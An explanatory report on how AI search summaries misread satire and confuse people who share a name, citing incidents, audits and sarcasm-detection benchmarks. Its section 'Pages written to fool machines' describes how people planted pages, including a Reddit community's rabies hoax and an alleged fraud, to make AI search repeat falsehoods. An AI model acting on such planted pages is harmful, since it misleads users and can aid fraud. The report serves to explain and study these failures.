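# Why AI search summaries misread satire and confuse people with the same name

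## How AI search summaries are made and where the two errors arise

An AI search summary is an answer that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes from web pages retrieved for a user's query. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary list of results. Two recurring errors in such summaries are reporting jokes as fact and attributing facts about one person to someone else with the same name. Both errors can occur even when the summary repeats its source accurately, because the source's author was joking or writing about someone else.

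AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly active users in May 2026, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. AI Mode, a version of Google Search that takes follow-up questions, had passed 1 billion. By July, Google had combined the two into a single search experience, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

How often a search produces a summary depends on what people type. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. Of the 5,000 taken from real users' searches, 51.5% produced an AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for only 13.7%. Grossman and colleagues also found a low rate for trending queries, 8.1%. Phrasing also matters. In Xu and colleagues'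 sample, 64.7% of questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other queries.

### From query to answer

These summaries use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system finds passages relevant to the query and puts them in the model's prompt, the text the model receives before it starts writing. The model then generates an answer from these passages. Google also calls this "grounding".

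Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the method in its simplest form. Before anyone searches, the system reduces each document to plain text, cuts the text into chunks and converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a query arrives, the system converts it in the same way and scores each chunk by its closeness to the query. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the chunk's vector d:

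sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The chunks with the highest scores go into the prompt together with the question. The score measures how close a chunk is in meaning to the question, not whether the chunk is sincere or about the right person. A spoof article about parking rules can score highly for a real question about them, and a page about the wrong John Smith contains the same name as a page about the right one.

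Google's AI summaries use its existing search engine to find pages. Google published the order of steps in November 2026 in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, and Schwartz (2026) quotes them in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The description below draws on both sources and on Google's other documents.

Google's systems first interpret the query and decide whether to answer it with a summary. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a summary should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and the systems have high confidence in its quality. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for site owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns"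 and "remove weeds without chemicals".

The search engine ranks pages for the query, and Google's systems check that the results are relevant. Snippets from those pages then go to a customised version of Google's Gemini model, which works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things. The model combines what it receives into one answer and cites pages that support it. Google runs further checks before the answer appears.

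Google chooses which links to display in a separate step, weighing the relevance and quality of the supporting pages against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. The links beside an answer may therefore be only some of the pages that support it, and a reader who opens them all may still miss the page that introduced a mistake.

Other companies use a similar method with different settings. DuckDuckGo describes its Search Assist feature as scanning the web for relevant content, generating a brief answer and linking to one or two sources. With so few sources, readers may see nothing else on the screen to show that one of them was a joke.

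### What the model sees of a page

People can recognise satire from the site's name, its other headlines, the pictures or a disclaimer at the bottom of the page. Someone looking up a name can tell they have the wrong person from a photograph of a stranger or the mention of a town where the person they want has never lived. Many of these details lie outside the passage that matches the query.

The model usually works from much less than a full page. In the simple form of RAG, it gets a few chunks of plain text, and a disclaimer further down the page is included only if its chunk also scores well against the query. Google's account refers to snippets, but the steps that Schwartz quotes don't specify how long these are or whether they include the site's name, the date or any label marking the page as humour. A model has a fair chance of recognising the satire if it receives the name of a well-known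 satirical newspaper along with a sentence, but if it receives only the sentence, it has to judge from the wording.

Google also does not publish the criteria or thresholds that decide when a summary appears, according to Xu and colleagues. It names only broad kinds of query for which it withholds summaries, such as sensitive or fast-changing topics. Outside researchers can only submit queries and record the results.

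The summaries draw on different pages from the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of different sources across both. The average for AI Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18, so on average fewer than one in five of the combined sources appeared in both.

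Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for its summaries by a different mechanism from its ordinary ranking. Query fan-out, in which the system also runs related searches, could explain at least part of the difference between a summary's sources and the ordinary results, since a page may rank well for a search the user never typed. Either way, users cannot reliably tell from their own results page which sources the model used.

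The two studies reached different conclusions about whether these other sources are worse. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews drew less on popular, educational and government sites, and relied on less credible sources for sensitive queries. Xu and colleagues scored each domain's credibility and found that the cited domains were more credible than those in the first-page results. The studies used different queries, dates and measures, so neither result refutes the other. Both studies predate the July merger of AI Overviews with AI Mode.

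In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published a rule that requires Google to explain clearly how its generative AI features use publishers' content and how it approaches attribution (CMA, 2026). The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* adds that Google must explain the steps it takes to "ensure and measure the factuality" of these features.

### Faithful and false

Factuality can mean either *faithfulness*, where a summary's claims agree with the sources the system retrieved, or *truth*, where they agree with the world. RAG targets faithfulness directly by tying the answer to the sources. It helps with truth only to the extent that the sources are true and the model correctly identifies what they are.

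An invented example shows how a summary can match its source and still be wrong when the source is a joke. A humour site publishes an article about the town of Eastmere that says, "From March, residents will need a £12 licence for each wheelbarrow." A newcomer who has heard somebody mention this searches for "do I need a wheelbarrow licence in Eastmere". The council has no page on the subject because it has no such rule. The search engine returns the humour site, and the summary reads, "Yes. From March, Eastmere residents need a licence for each wheelbarrow, which costs £12." The price, month and town all match the article, and the linked page contains the claim.

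For names, suppose two women are called Dora Tanswick. One is a dentist in Eastmere. The other lives 300 miles away in Port Hallam and has pleaded guilty to insurance fraud, as her local newspaper reported. A patient searches for "Dora Tanswick dentist". The system retrieves the dental practice's page and the newspaper report, and the summary reads: "Dora Tanswick is a dentist in Eastmere. She pleaded guilty to insurance fraud." This time both sources are sincere and correct, but the word "she" wrongly attributes the other woman's guilty plea to the dentist.

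Checking a summary against its citations will often miss both errors. Xu and colleagues ran this kind of check on AI Overviews, splitting them into 98,020 atomic claims (statements small enough to test one at a time) and comparing each with the pages cited for it. They judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited page contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and the text their software could retrieve did not address a further 7.0%. Some claims in the second group may have had support that the software failed to collect.

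The wheelbarrow licence would fall among the other 89%. The dentist's conviction quite possibly would too, because a checker would find the claim "Dora Tanswick pleaded guilty to insurance fraud" in the newspaper report. The 11% figure therefore measures a different problem and can't be used to work out how often summaries misread satire or confuse namesakes. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of a source was largely independent of the faithfulness of the claims drawn from it, so citing better sites would not by itself make the summaries more faithful.

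### Two assumptions about every passage

To get from "this page contains the sentence" to "this is the answer", a summariser has to take two things for granted about each passage it uses:

- the author means it
- it is about the entity that the user asked about.

A sincere author writing about the right person may still be wrong. This is the ordinary problem of unreliable sources, which exists with or without an AI summary.

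Both assumptions are reasonable because most writing on the web is sincere, and most passages that a search engine returns for a name are about the person the user meant, at least when that person is well known. A system that treated every sentence as doubtful would answer very few questions. Companies also have some safeguards. Google, for example, reports that it has added protections against satirical content. But a summary can still be wrong when either assumption fails and the system doesn't catch it.

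The assumption of sincerity fails for satire, irony and sarcasm. *Satire* states false or exaggerated things to mock or criticise, and its author expects readers to notice, whereas a hoaxer hopes they won't. *Irony* is saying something other than what one means, such as remarking on the lovely weather during a downpour. *Sarcasm* is irony aimed at a target, such as saying "brilliant parking" to a driver who has just hit a wall. Satire often fills a whole article in the style of a news report, while sarcasm may be a single line in an otherwise serious forum thread. A *literal reading* takes any of these as a sincere claim of fact. The best-known case is the 2024 AI Overview that repeated a joke recommendation to eat rocks.

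The other assumption concerns *entities*, the particular people, places or organisations that texts are about, as distinct from their names. *Namesakes* are different entities that share a name, and *conflation* means treating facts about two namesakes as facts about one. An AI Overview did this when it confused the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac with another man.

Conflation can begin earlier than literal reading usually does. If the user types only a name, the system has to determine which person the user means before it can judge whether any page is relevant. Fan-out may make this harder. If a search for "Dora Tanswick dentist" leads the model to search for "Dora Tanswick news" as well, the second search omits the word that distinguishes the dentist from another woman with the same name.

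### How the two errors differ from invention

Much of the public discussion of false AI answers concerns hallucination. In RAG, Gao and colleagues use the word for content that the retrieved text does not support. The model has either made something up or drawn on its training and got it wrong.

Google has long argued that its summaries seldom fail in this way. In a post of May 2024, written after the rocks answer and other odd results had spread on social media, it attributed most errors to misread queries, to "misinterpreting a nuance of language on the web", or to a shortage of good information. It said the rocks overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the few websites that dealt with the question. That explanation is right for the rocks overview, but Google's general claim is too optimistic, since Xu and colleagues found two years later that 4.1% of claims conflicted with their own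 citations. Some overviews have no web source at all. Grossman and colleagues found 56 queries for which Google generated an overview without one, including a request for the letters of the English alphabet.

Checking the retrieved passages can, in principle, distinguish the errors. If the claim appears in none of them, the model invented it. If it appears as a joke, the summary has presented the joke as fact. If it appears in a passage as a claim about another person, the summary has confused the two people.

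Conflation is harder to classify, because whether it counts as a failure of faithfulness depends on whether the judge checks who each name refers to. No page in the example says that the Eastmere dentist committed fraud, so a strict judge who read the summary's two sentences together would call them unsupported. A judge who split them into atomic claims and checked only that the names matched would pass both.

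This distinction affects the choice of remedy. The natural way to reduce invention is to make the model follow its sources more closely, but that would not fix the wheelbarrow licence error, because the model would still report the same price and month.

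## How jokes end up as sources for an answer

A joke can go through as many as five steps on its way into an AI search summary, though few jokes go through all of them:

- Someone asks a question that few or no serious pages deal with.
- The search engine ranks pages by relevance, and the joke matches the query closely.
- A serious website republishes the joke.
- The passage loses the name of the original site, its date or the label that marks it as humour.
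- The model restates the passage in a neutral voice.

Outsiders can see which pages exist, which ones a summary cites and how it words the answer. They can't see the snippets the model received, so any claim that a label went missing inside the system is an inference.

### Questions without a serious answer

A *data void* is a query for which little or no serious content exists, so a joke or hoax may be the best match. Search engines rank pages against each other, so one page comes first even if none is good.

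The best-documented example is the question "How many rocks should I eat?" In May 2024, Google wrote that practically nobody had asked this before screenshots of the answer spread, and that few web pages considered the question seriously, a gap it called a "data void." Doctors have little reason to publish advice against eating rocks, but The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, had published an article in which geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day.

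Anyone who makes up a name for something also creates a data void. In 2017, a neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic invented "Kyloren syndrome" for a parody paper written to expose flaws in scientific publishing. Seven years later, Neuroskeptic found an AI Overview that described the syndrome as a real condition that mothers pass to their children through mutations in mitochondrial DNA. The overview cited the parody paper, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition*.

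This void was only partial, because an ordinary Google search immediately showed that the paper was satirical. Two other systems also avoided the mistake. ChatGPT's search feature attributed the syndrome to a parody article, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, did not cite the paper, although its answer digressed into the psychological problems of the Star Wars character Kylo Ren. Google's model therefore failed after retrieval, when it had the paper but did not identify it as satire. It is unknown how much of the paper the model was given.

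### Jokes among serious pages

Gruber (2024) quotes a Google overview for the query "cheese not sticking to pizza" that suggested mixing the cheese into the sauce and also advised users to "mix about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue in with the sauce". The Irish news site The Journal attributed the glue advice to a facetious comment in a ten-year-old thread on the discussion site Reddit. A data void does not explain this error, because many people write about making pizza and Google evidently had other material on the subject.

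Google confirmed that sarcastic forum posts had got into its overviews and gave the glue as an example of the bad advice that forums can produce. It did not explain why its systems chose this comment. One likely reason is that forum threads often start with a question worded much like a search, so the thread scores well for relevance whatever the tone of the replies. Readers of the thread would have seen that the advice came from a user with an obscene screen name, which the quoted overview did not mention.

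Also in May 2024, people who searched for information about an eruption of Mount Rainier, a volcano near Seattle, got an overview that used a 2022 story from The Needling. The satirical site describes itself as "Seattle's Only Real Fake News". In the story, geologists promise that the volcano will not erupt during the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". The technology news site GeekWire reported that the story stayed in the overview for a few days.

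GeekWire mentions no copy on another website, so Google appears to have taken the story directly from The Needling, whose name was on the page. There is plenty of serious writing about Mount Rainier. The most likely explanation is that the headline closely matched people's questions and the model then failed to detect the satire, but both parts are inferred.

The Needling's founder, Alexa Vaughn, saw a similar mistake on Facebook, where Meta's AI summarises readers' comments. Under a post linking to one of her stories, the summary described some comments as humorous but others as "skeptical about the report's claims", still referring to the story as a report.

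### Copies on serious websites

The overview about eating rocks cited ResFrac, a geological software company that had reposted the article's text on its website, rather than The Onion. ResFrac explains in an update to *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) that it reposted the article because The Onion had illustrated it with a photograph of a geophysicist who advises the company. The Journal, however, wrote that ResFrac had "scraped" the text, which suggests automatic copying.

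People who knew the geophysicist presumably got the joke, but the page had the company's name at the top and no label identifying the text as satire. Before the May 2024 update, the main clue to its origin was a link to the full article. A filter that excluded The Onion's own website would not have caught this page. ResFrac's page and The Journal's account show that the text was republished without The Onion's masthead. Google's systems may also have given the page extra weight because it was on a geology company's site, but that is a guess.

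A correction may also fail to reach republished copies of a joke. Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a news site for a town in Wales, and used to publish an invented story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the figure and a quotation from a resident. That afternoon he marked the story as a prank. The next day he found that a larger national news website had used it without his permission, and he could not get that version removed.

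On 1 April 2025, Black searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. His screenshot, described in the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, also shows an article repeating the claim on a website for learner drivers.

The copying and the correction are both documented, but it is not clear which page the overview relied on. Black believed that Google had used his article. If so, the system had a page labelled as a prank and either lost or ignored the label. If it used one of the copies, that page probably had no such label. The overview's only sign of doubt was the word "reportedly".

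Jokes can also appear under a serious name without anyone copying them, since many broadcasters and newspapers publish their own comedy. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test that year in which 22 public media organisations checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. Radio France asked Google's Gemini about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute at Donald Trump's inauguration, and Gemini answered that Musk had "an erection in his right arm".

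Gemini apparently took a comedian's satirical column at face value, according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*. Press Gazette adds that the answer named a satirical Radio France segment as its source but linked to a YouTube video from The Telegraph, so someone who followed the link to check the claim would not have reached the comedian. The broadcaster's name may have made the joke look like news, but this is only an inference.

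### Labels that do not prevent the error

The Encyclopedia of Arkansas, a reference work on the state's history, publishes one joke entry each April Fools' Day. These entries have their own section of the website, and each has a subheading identifying it as an April Fools' joke.

Guy Lancaster, editor of the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, searched Google for the history of caber tossing (a Scottish sport of throwing a long wooden pole) in Arkansas. The AI Overview drew on the encyclopedia's joke entry without indicating that it was a joke. Roberts Library's *Behind the Scenes at the EOA* explains that the entry dates from 2018 and features a tournament whose initials contain a swear word. Lancaster described the search in the encyclopedia's *How Much Can You Trust AI?*, which the Roberts Library lists under 21 July 2026, two years after Google announced that it had limited the use of satire in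 overviews.

Lancaster also asked whether an Arkansas poet might have influenced Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The overview took a joke entry about a poem called "The Possum" literally, and this time it also misreported the entry. It named Albert Pike as the poet, but according to the entry, he published the poem and did not write it. It also claimed that both poems place an ominous creature near the entrance to the room, but the possum in the entry sits on a jug of moonshine. The model may have taken that detail from "The Raven", in which the bird perches above a door.

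The labels on the encyclopedia's pages and the system's use of its entries are both documented, but how the system handled the labels is not. It may have passed the model a snippet without the subheading, or the model may have received the label and failed to account for it. These faults would need different fixes.

Lancaster found the same problem in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk. Its article on the state legislator Madison K. Moran draws almost entirely on a joke entry about a "breeches panic". Search engines can retrieve Grokipedia's articles, so an article like this could pass the joke on to other systems without the encyclopedia's label, although Lancaster does not report that this has happened.

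### The change of voice

The final step is the easiest to document because readers can compare the summary with the joke. The text on ResFrac's page becomes steadily more absurd, going from an average American diet "severely lacking" in sediment, to a five-pound cobblestone as a possible serving, to several people in hospital after trying to eat boulders.

In the version that Gruber quotes, the overview recommends eating a small rock every day for its minerals and vitamins. It omits the cobblestone and the boulders, and adds that some people advise against eating pebbles regularly because they can get stuck in the large intestine. This warning makes the answer sound like a balanced summary of medical opinion, but it is not in the text on ResFrac's page, so either it came from another source or the model generated it.

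Other users got different wording. The Journal describes an answer that kept more of the joke, including the fictional doctor and the tip about hiding rocks in ice cream and peanut butter. According to Fortune (2024), a reporter's query returned the statement that "eating the right rocks can be good for you". That version leaves out even the geologists, whose strange recommendation might have made a reader suspicious.

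The Journal also reproduces a post by Tom Warren, a technology journalist, noting that the rocks advice had appeared in Google's featured snippets. These boxes, which are older than AI Overviews, show a passage from a web page above the ordinary results. Google's systems could therefore select the joke as an answer without a language model rewriting it. But a reader of a featured snippet sees the page's own words and has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

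The tone of AI answers makes this harder. The EBU and BBC criticised the assistants in their report on the 2025 test for sounding confident and failing to express uncertainty. The assistants also refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. A system that answers nearly everything will seldom respond to a data void by saying it has found nothing serious.

### Pages written to fool machines

The jokes above were written for people who would recognise them as jokes. Some people write false pages to see whether AI systems will repeat them. These pages are hoaxes aimed at AI systems even when everyone else reads them as jokes, and getting better at recognising humour would not necessarily protect a system against them.

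In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. The list also included invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to his account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

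Despite that title, the cause was almost certainly retrieval rather than training, because companies do not retrain their models within a day of a new page appearing. There was also fairly clearly a data void, since Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of searches on the subject is a flat line. Strictly, this shows only that nobody was searching for the subject, but few people were probably writing about it either.

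Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat the claim. Germain wrote that it "wasn't fooled", but Gizmodo said Claude might have been slower to find the page. Only the first explanation would mean that Claude was better at judging sources.

The other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. If the added line caused the change, the systems were judging the author's sincerity from the text of the page, where a dishonest author can write anything. But this is one reporter's impression of one page, and chatbots' answers vary between attempts, so the change may have had another cause.

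The false claim did not last. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a list of hypothetical champions and, when pressed, called Germain's title fake and linked to his page. The companies may have intervened. News coverage had also begun to fill the data void with pages explaining the hoax.

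A similar experiment had already confused people who run websites. In January 2026, a user of the forum WebmasterWorld (2026) complained that Google's AI was describing in detail an "Authenticity Update" to the company's search rankings. Google's list of updates did not include it. The user had also seen a post about the update by Lily Ray, a search specialist, but found it hard to judge because it contained a joke. Ray replied that the update did not exist and that she was running an experiment on influencing AI search.

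In the most elaborate case, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature showed users the false claim in June 2026 that Donald Trump and JD Vance had both died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. The community had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. In the fullest version of the story, Vance has rabies and bites Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. advises that the bite will confer something like "superpowers".

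A website called WKNA49 then ran the story as news. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that Search Assist cited that article together with an unrelated ABC News report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, and suggests that its article looked like corroboration. The writer at Tom's Guide mistook the site for an official news channel.

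Republication is well documented in this case, but the role of the query is less certain. A copy of a report by the technology site Futurism, posted on the forum Lemmy, describes a screenshot in which the user had typed "when did trump die of rabies". If that was the usual query, it helps to explain the result. Many pages mention Trump, but only the hoax answers a question that assumes he has died of rabies, so a data void can exist even for someone so widely written about.

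DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It corrected the answer and planned further updates. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, notes that the company's AI features use other companies' models, and that most of those listed are small, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Dellinger does not identify which model wrote this answer, so the error cannot be attributed to any one of them.

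Criminals can use the same method. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, September 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to support his claim to be an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Although this was not satire, the overviews failed in the same way, by repeating false pages that someone had planted.

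Fortune compares the errors of 2024 with older pranks called Googlebombs, in which people linked a chosen phrase to a web page until the page ranked highly for it. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop them. Those pranks generally needed many people to create links, while Germain needed just one page on a subject that nobody else had written about.

### Why famous examples cannot give an error rate

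Viral examples can't establish an error rate because they include only some of the errors and don't show the total number of answers. People share answers that are funny or alarming and don't share the thousands of dull ones. Some also type strange questions hoping for a strange reply.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience. Google later said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including those showing overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, which it said had never appeared. The rocks and glue answers were real, since Google discussed both.

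The argument about uncommon queries fits the rocks case better than the others, since it is not unusual to want cheese to stay on a pizza or to wonder whether a nearby volcano will erupt. Rare errors can also add up. If one summary in a million reported a joke as fact, a billion summaries would contain a thousand such errors.

The one rate Google published is for violations of its content policies, which it found on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so a false claim about roundabouts would not normally count.

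Viral examples may also leave out the errors that matter most. Advice to eat rocks spreads because almost everyone can see that it is wrong, but a plausible joke may go unnoticed. Black, Lancaster, Neuroskeptic and Germain each discovered the error because they had written or published the false story themselves. Most other readers would have had no reason to doubt that Cwmbran had a record number of roundabouts.

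Studies that start from a fixed set of questions avoid much of this bias, but the existing ones measure accuracy more broadly. The EBU and BBC found significant accuracy problems in 20% of responses, and outdated information was among the most common problems. The audit by Xu and colleagues would not flag a joke that the summary had copied correctly. The companies could count misread jokes in their own records, but when The Decoder asked Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity for their error rates, none provided any or confirmed that it tracked them.

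## How well language models recognise irony and satire

Only the companies that run AI search can count how often their summaries misread a joke, but anyone can give a language model a text and ask whether its author was serious. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts with known answers. These tests are easier than the real task in one respect, because the model can tell from the question that the text may be a joke. A model writing a search summary gets no such hint and has to answer a question about facts at the same time.

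### What the benchmarks contain

Most of these benchmarks require a yes or no answer to whether a text is ironic (or sarcastic, or satirical). A model's score measures how closely its answers match the labels, so it matters who decided which texts were ironic. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers put together several well-known collections. The table shows two of these, SemEval-2018 Task 3 and iSarcasmEval, alongside two others.

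| Benchmark | Texts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 Task 3 | Tweets | Hashtags such as #irony, #sarcasm and #not, then checks by human annotators |
| SARC | Reddit comments | The "/s" that some users add to mark their own sarcasm |
| iSarcasmEval | Short texts | The people who wrote the texts |
| Onion and HuffPost headlines | News headlines | The publisher |

Hashtags make irony easy to find because writers label it themselves, but the hashtags are not very reliable. Zhang and colleagues also used a collection of about 51,000 tweets that relied on hashtags alone, and removed 7,804 of them (15%) as noise. The manual checks in SemEval were meant to reduce this problem.

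Reddit's "/s" has a different weakness, which is that many sarcastic comments lack it. People tend to add it when they fear that readers will take them seriously. SARC labels unmarked comments as sincere, and would do the same with the comment recommending glue on pizza unless its author had added "/s".

iSarcasmEval uses labels from the people who wrote the texts, who were asked whether they were being sarcastic. This method comes closest to what matters for a search summary, because a summary that repeats a joke as fact is wrong even if no other reader could have spotted the joke. But the text alone may not contain enough clues to show the writer's intent, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that the model reads badly.

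Other kinds of sarcasm hardly appear in these collections. In Nigeria, for example, switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that benchmarks built from English-only texts don't capture this.

### When the label is the publisher

The fourth collection uses the simplest labels, counting every headline from The Onion as sarcastic and every headline from HuffPost as serious. At a summer school in June 2023, a team of students gave ChatGPT 50 of each and asked it to sort them. It identified 28 of the 50 Onion headlines as sarcastic and 43 of the 50 HuffPost headlines as serious, according to De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

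Accuracy hides the difference between missing a joke and seeing one that isn't there, so researchers usually report other measures as well:

precision = satirical texts correctly flagged / all texts flagged

recall = satirical texts correctly flagged / all satirical texts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ChatGPT flagged 35 headlines and was right about 28 of them, a precision of 80%. Its recall was 28 out of 50, or 56%, which gives an F1 of about 66%. Many studies report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for satirical and serious texts.

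One of the headlines ChatGPT failed to recognise as satire was "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky". When the students asked about it, ChatGPT described it as a straightforward and obvious observation based on NASA's findings, without recognising that the obviousness was the joke.

In earlier work, two models trained specifically on this collection had reached accuracies of 85% and 90%, and the students concluded that such models detect sarcasm better than ChatGPT. Part of the gap may come from the training data, however. A model trained on thousands of headlines from two publishers can score well by learning to tell the publishers apart by their usual subjects, phrases and headline lengths, without learning anything about satire.

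McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tested this idea on almost 330,000 German articles from four regular news sites and eleven satirical ones. They built a neural network with a shared part that reads the article and passes what it has extracted to two classifiers. One classifier decides whether the article is satire, and the other tries to name the publisher. During training, the shared part adjusts itself to help the first classifier and hinder the second:

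θ ← θ − η (∂Jₛ/∂θ − λ ∂Jₚ/∂θ)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the shared part, Jₛ and Jₚ are the errors of the satire and publisher classifiers, and η is the size of each adjustment. Ordinary training would change θ to reduce both errors. The minus sign before λ makes training change θ to increase the publisher classifier's error instead, so the publisher becomes harder to identify. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

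With λ at 0.2, the F1 for naming the publisher fell from 49.3% to 39.5%, barely above the 37.8% that comes from always naming the most common one. The F1 for detecting satire fell only from 66.5% to 66.0%, so the network could detect satire about as well with much less information about the publisher. When McHardy and colleagues raised λ to 0.7, the F1 for satire dropped to 56.6%, which suggests that some clues to satire also identify the publisher and that nobody can separate them completely.

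The researchers also looked at which words each network gave most weight. One article came from Der Postillon, a satirical site that signs its reports "dpo" in imitation of the German news agency dpa. The ordinary network gave most weight to "dpo", while the network trained to ignore publishers gave weight to the words for "series of murders" instead. A second article joked that refugees' families might join them only if the mothers-in-law came too. It contained no words unique to a publisher. The ordinary network weighted the whole sentence evenly, while the other gave most weight to the joke. These two examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

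The same publishers appeared in the training and test articles, so this experiment can't show how well a detector works on a new site. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, had already tested a simpler classifier on new sites, using about 64,000 German-language articles. Stöckl removed publishers' marks and authors' names from the text. The classifier's F1 for satire was 96.9% when it had seen other articles from the same sites. A version trained to name the publisher was right 98.4% of the time, so the articles still contained many signs of house style.

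Stöckl then withheld one newspaper and one satirical site from training and tested the classifier on those two alone. Its F1 score dropped to 76.3%. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of the withheld newspaper's articles as satire, compared with about 0.1% of serious articles from publishers in its training data.

Larger models not trained for the task can take similar shortcuts. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews research that found misinformation detectors, including language models that are only prompted, often judge a text's truthfulness by its style. In one experiment it describes, rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets, which news satire also imitates, lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%.

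A search system can reasonably use the publisher's identity to recognise satire, as people do. But that identity can mislead it when a joke appears somewhere unexpected, such as the page on ResFrac's website that repeated The Onion's article about eating rocks, or an April Fools' entry in an otherwise serious encyclopedia. A benchmark in which every joke comes from a comedy site provides very little evidence of how well a system handles these cases.

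### Results from 2024 to early 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared eleven large language models with smaller ones on six sarcasm datasets. They fine-tuned the smaller models, which means training them further on labelled texts, but only prompted the large ones, sometimes including a few examples. RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, averaged an F1 score of about 72.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the large models, averaged 64.5% without examples and 67.5% with two.

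The averages hide differences between datasets. Without any examples, GPT-4 Turbo beat RoBERTa by 76.5% to 72.0% on SemEval-2018 Task 3 and by 78.7% to 69.9% on a set of posts from online debates, but lost by 39.8% to 63.5% on iSarcasmEval. The last comparison is doubtful because RoBERTa's published accuracy, precision and recall can't all be correct for the 299 test posts given to the large models. The two scores may have been calculated differently or on different posts.

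On iSarcasmEval, the large language models mostly erred by taking sincere posts for sarcasm, the opposite of the mistake in the rocks and glue answers. Only about one post in eight was sarcastic, but Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, labelled almost every post sarcastic. It found all the sarcastic posts, but only 12.8% of the posts it labelled sarcastic actually were (its precision). ChatGPT found 91.7% of the sarcastic posts, with a precision of only 14.3%.

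The same thing happened with a Gemini model in a later test on SemEval-2018 Task 3. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a basic prompt, the model correctly identified 99% of the ironic tweets but only 6% of the sincere ones. Its macro-F1 was 41%, compared with 73% for a GPT model. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score to 60% but lowered GPT's to 66%. A model's apparent skill at irony can therefore depend a good deal on how the prompt is worded.

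Some researchers have also tested whether models can identify the type of sarcasm. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked models to label lines of dialogue as not sarcastic or as one of seven types of sarcasm: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging or manic. The dataset contained 690 lines from an existing sarcasm collection. Four annotators labelled each line, and a label stood if at least three agreed. Otherwise, they discussed the line and voted.

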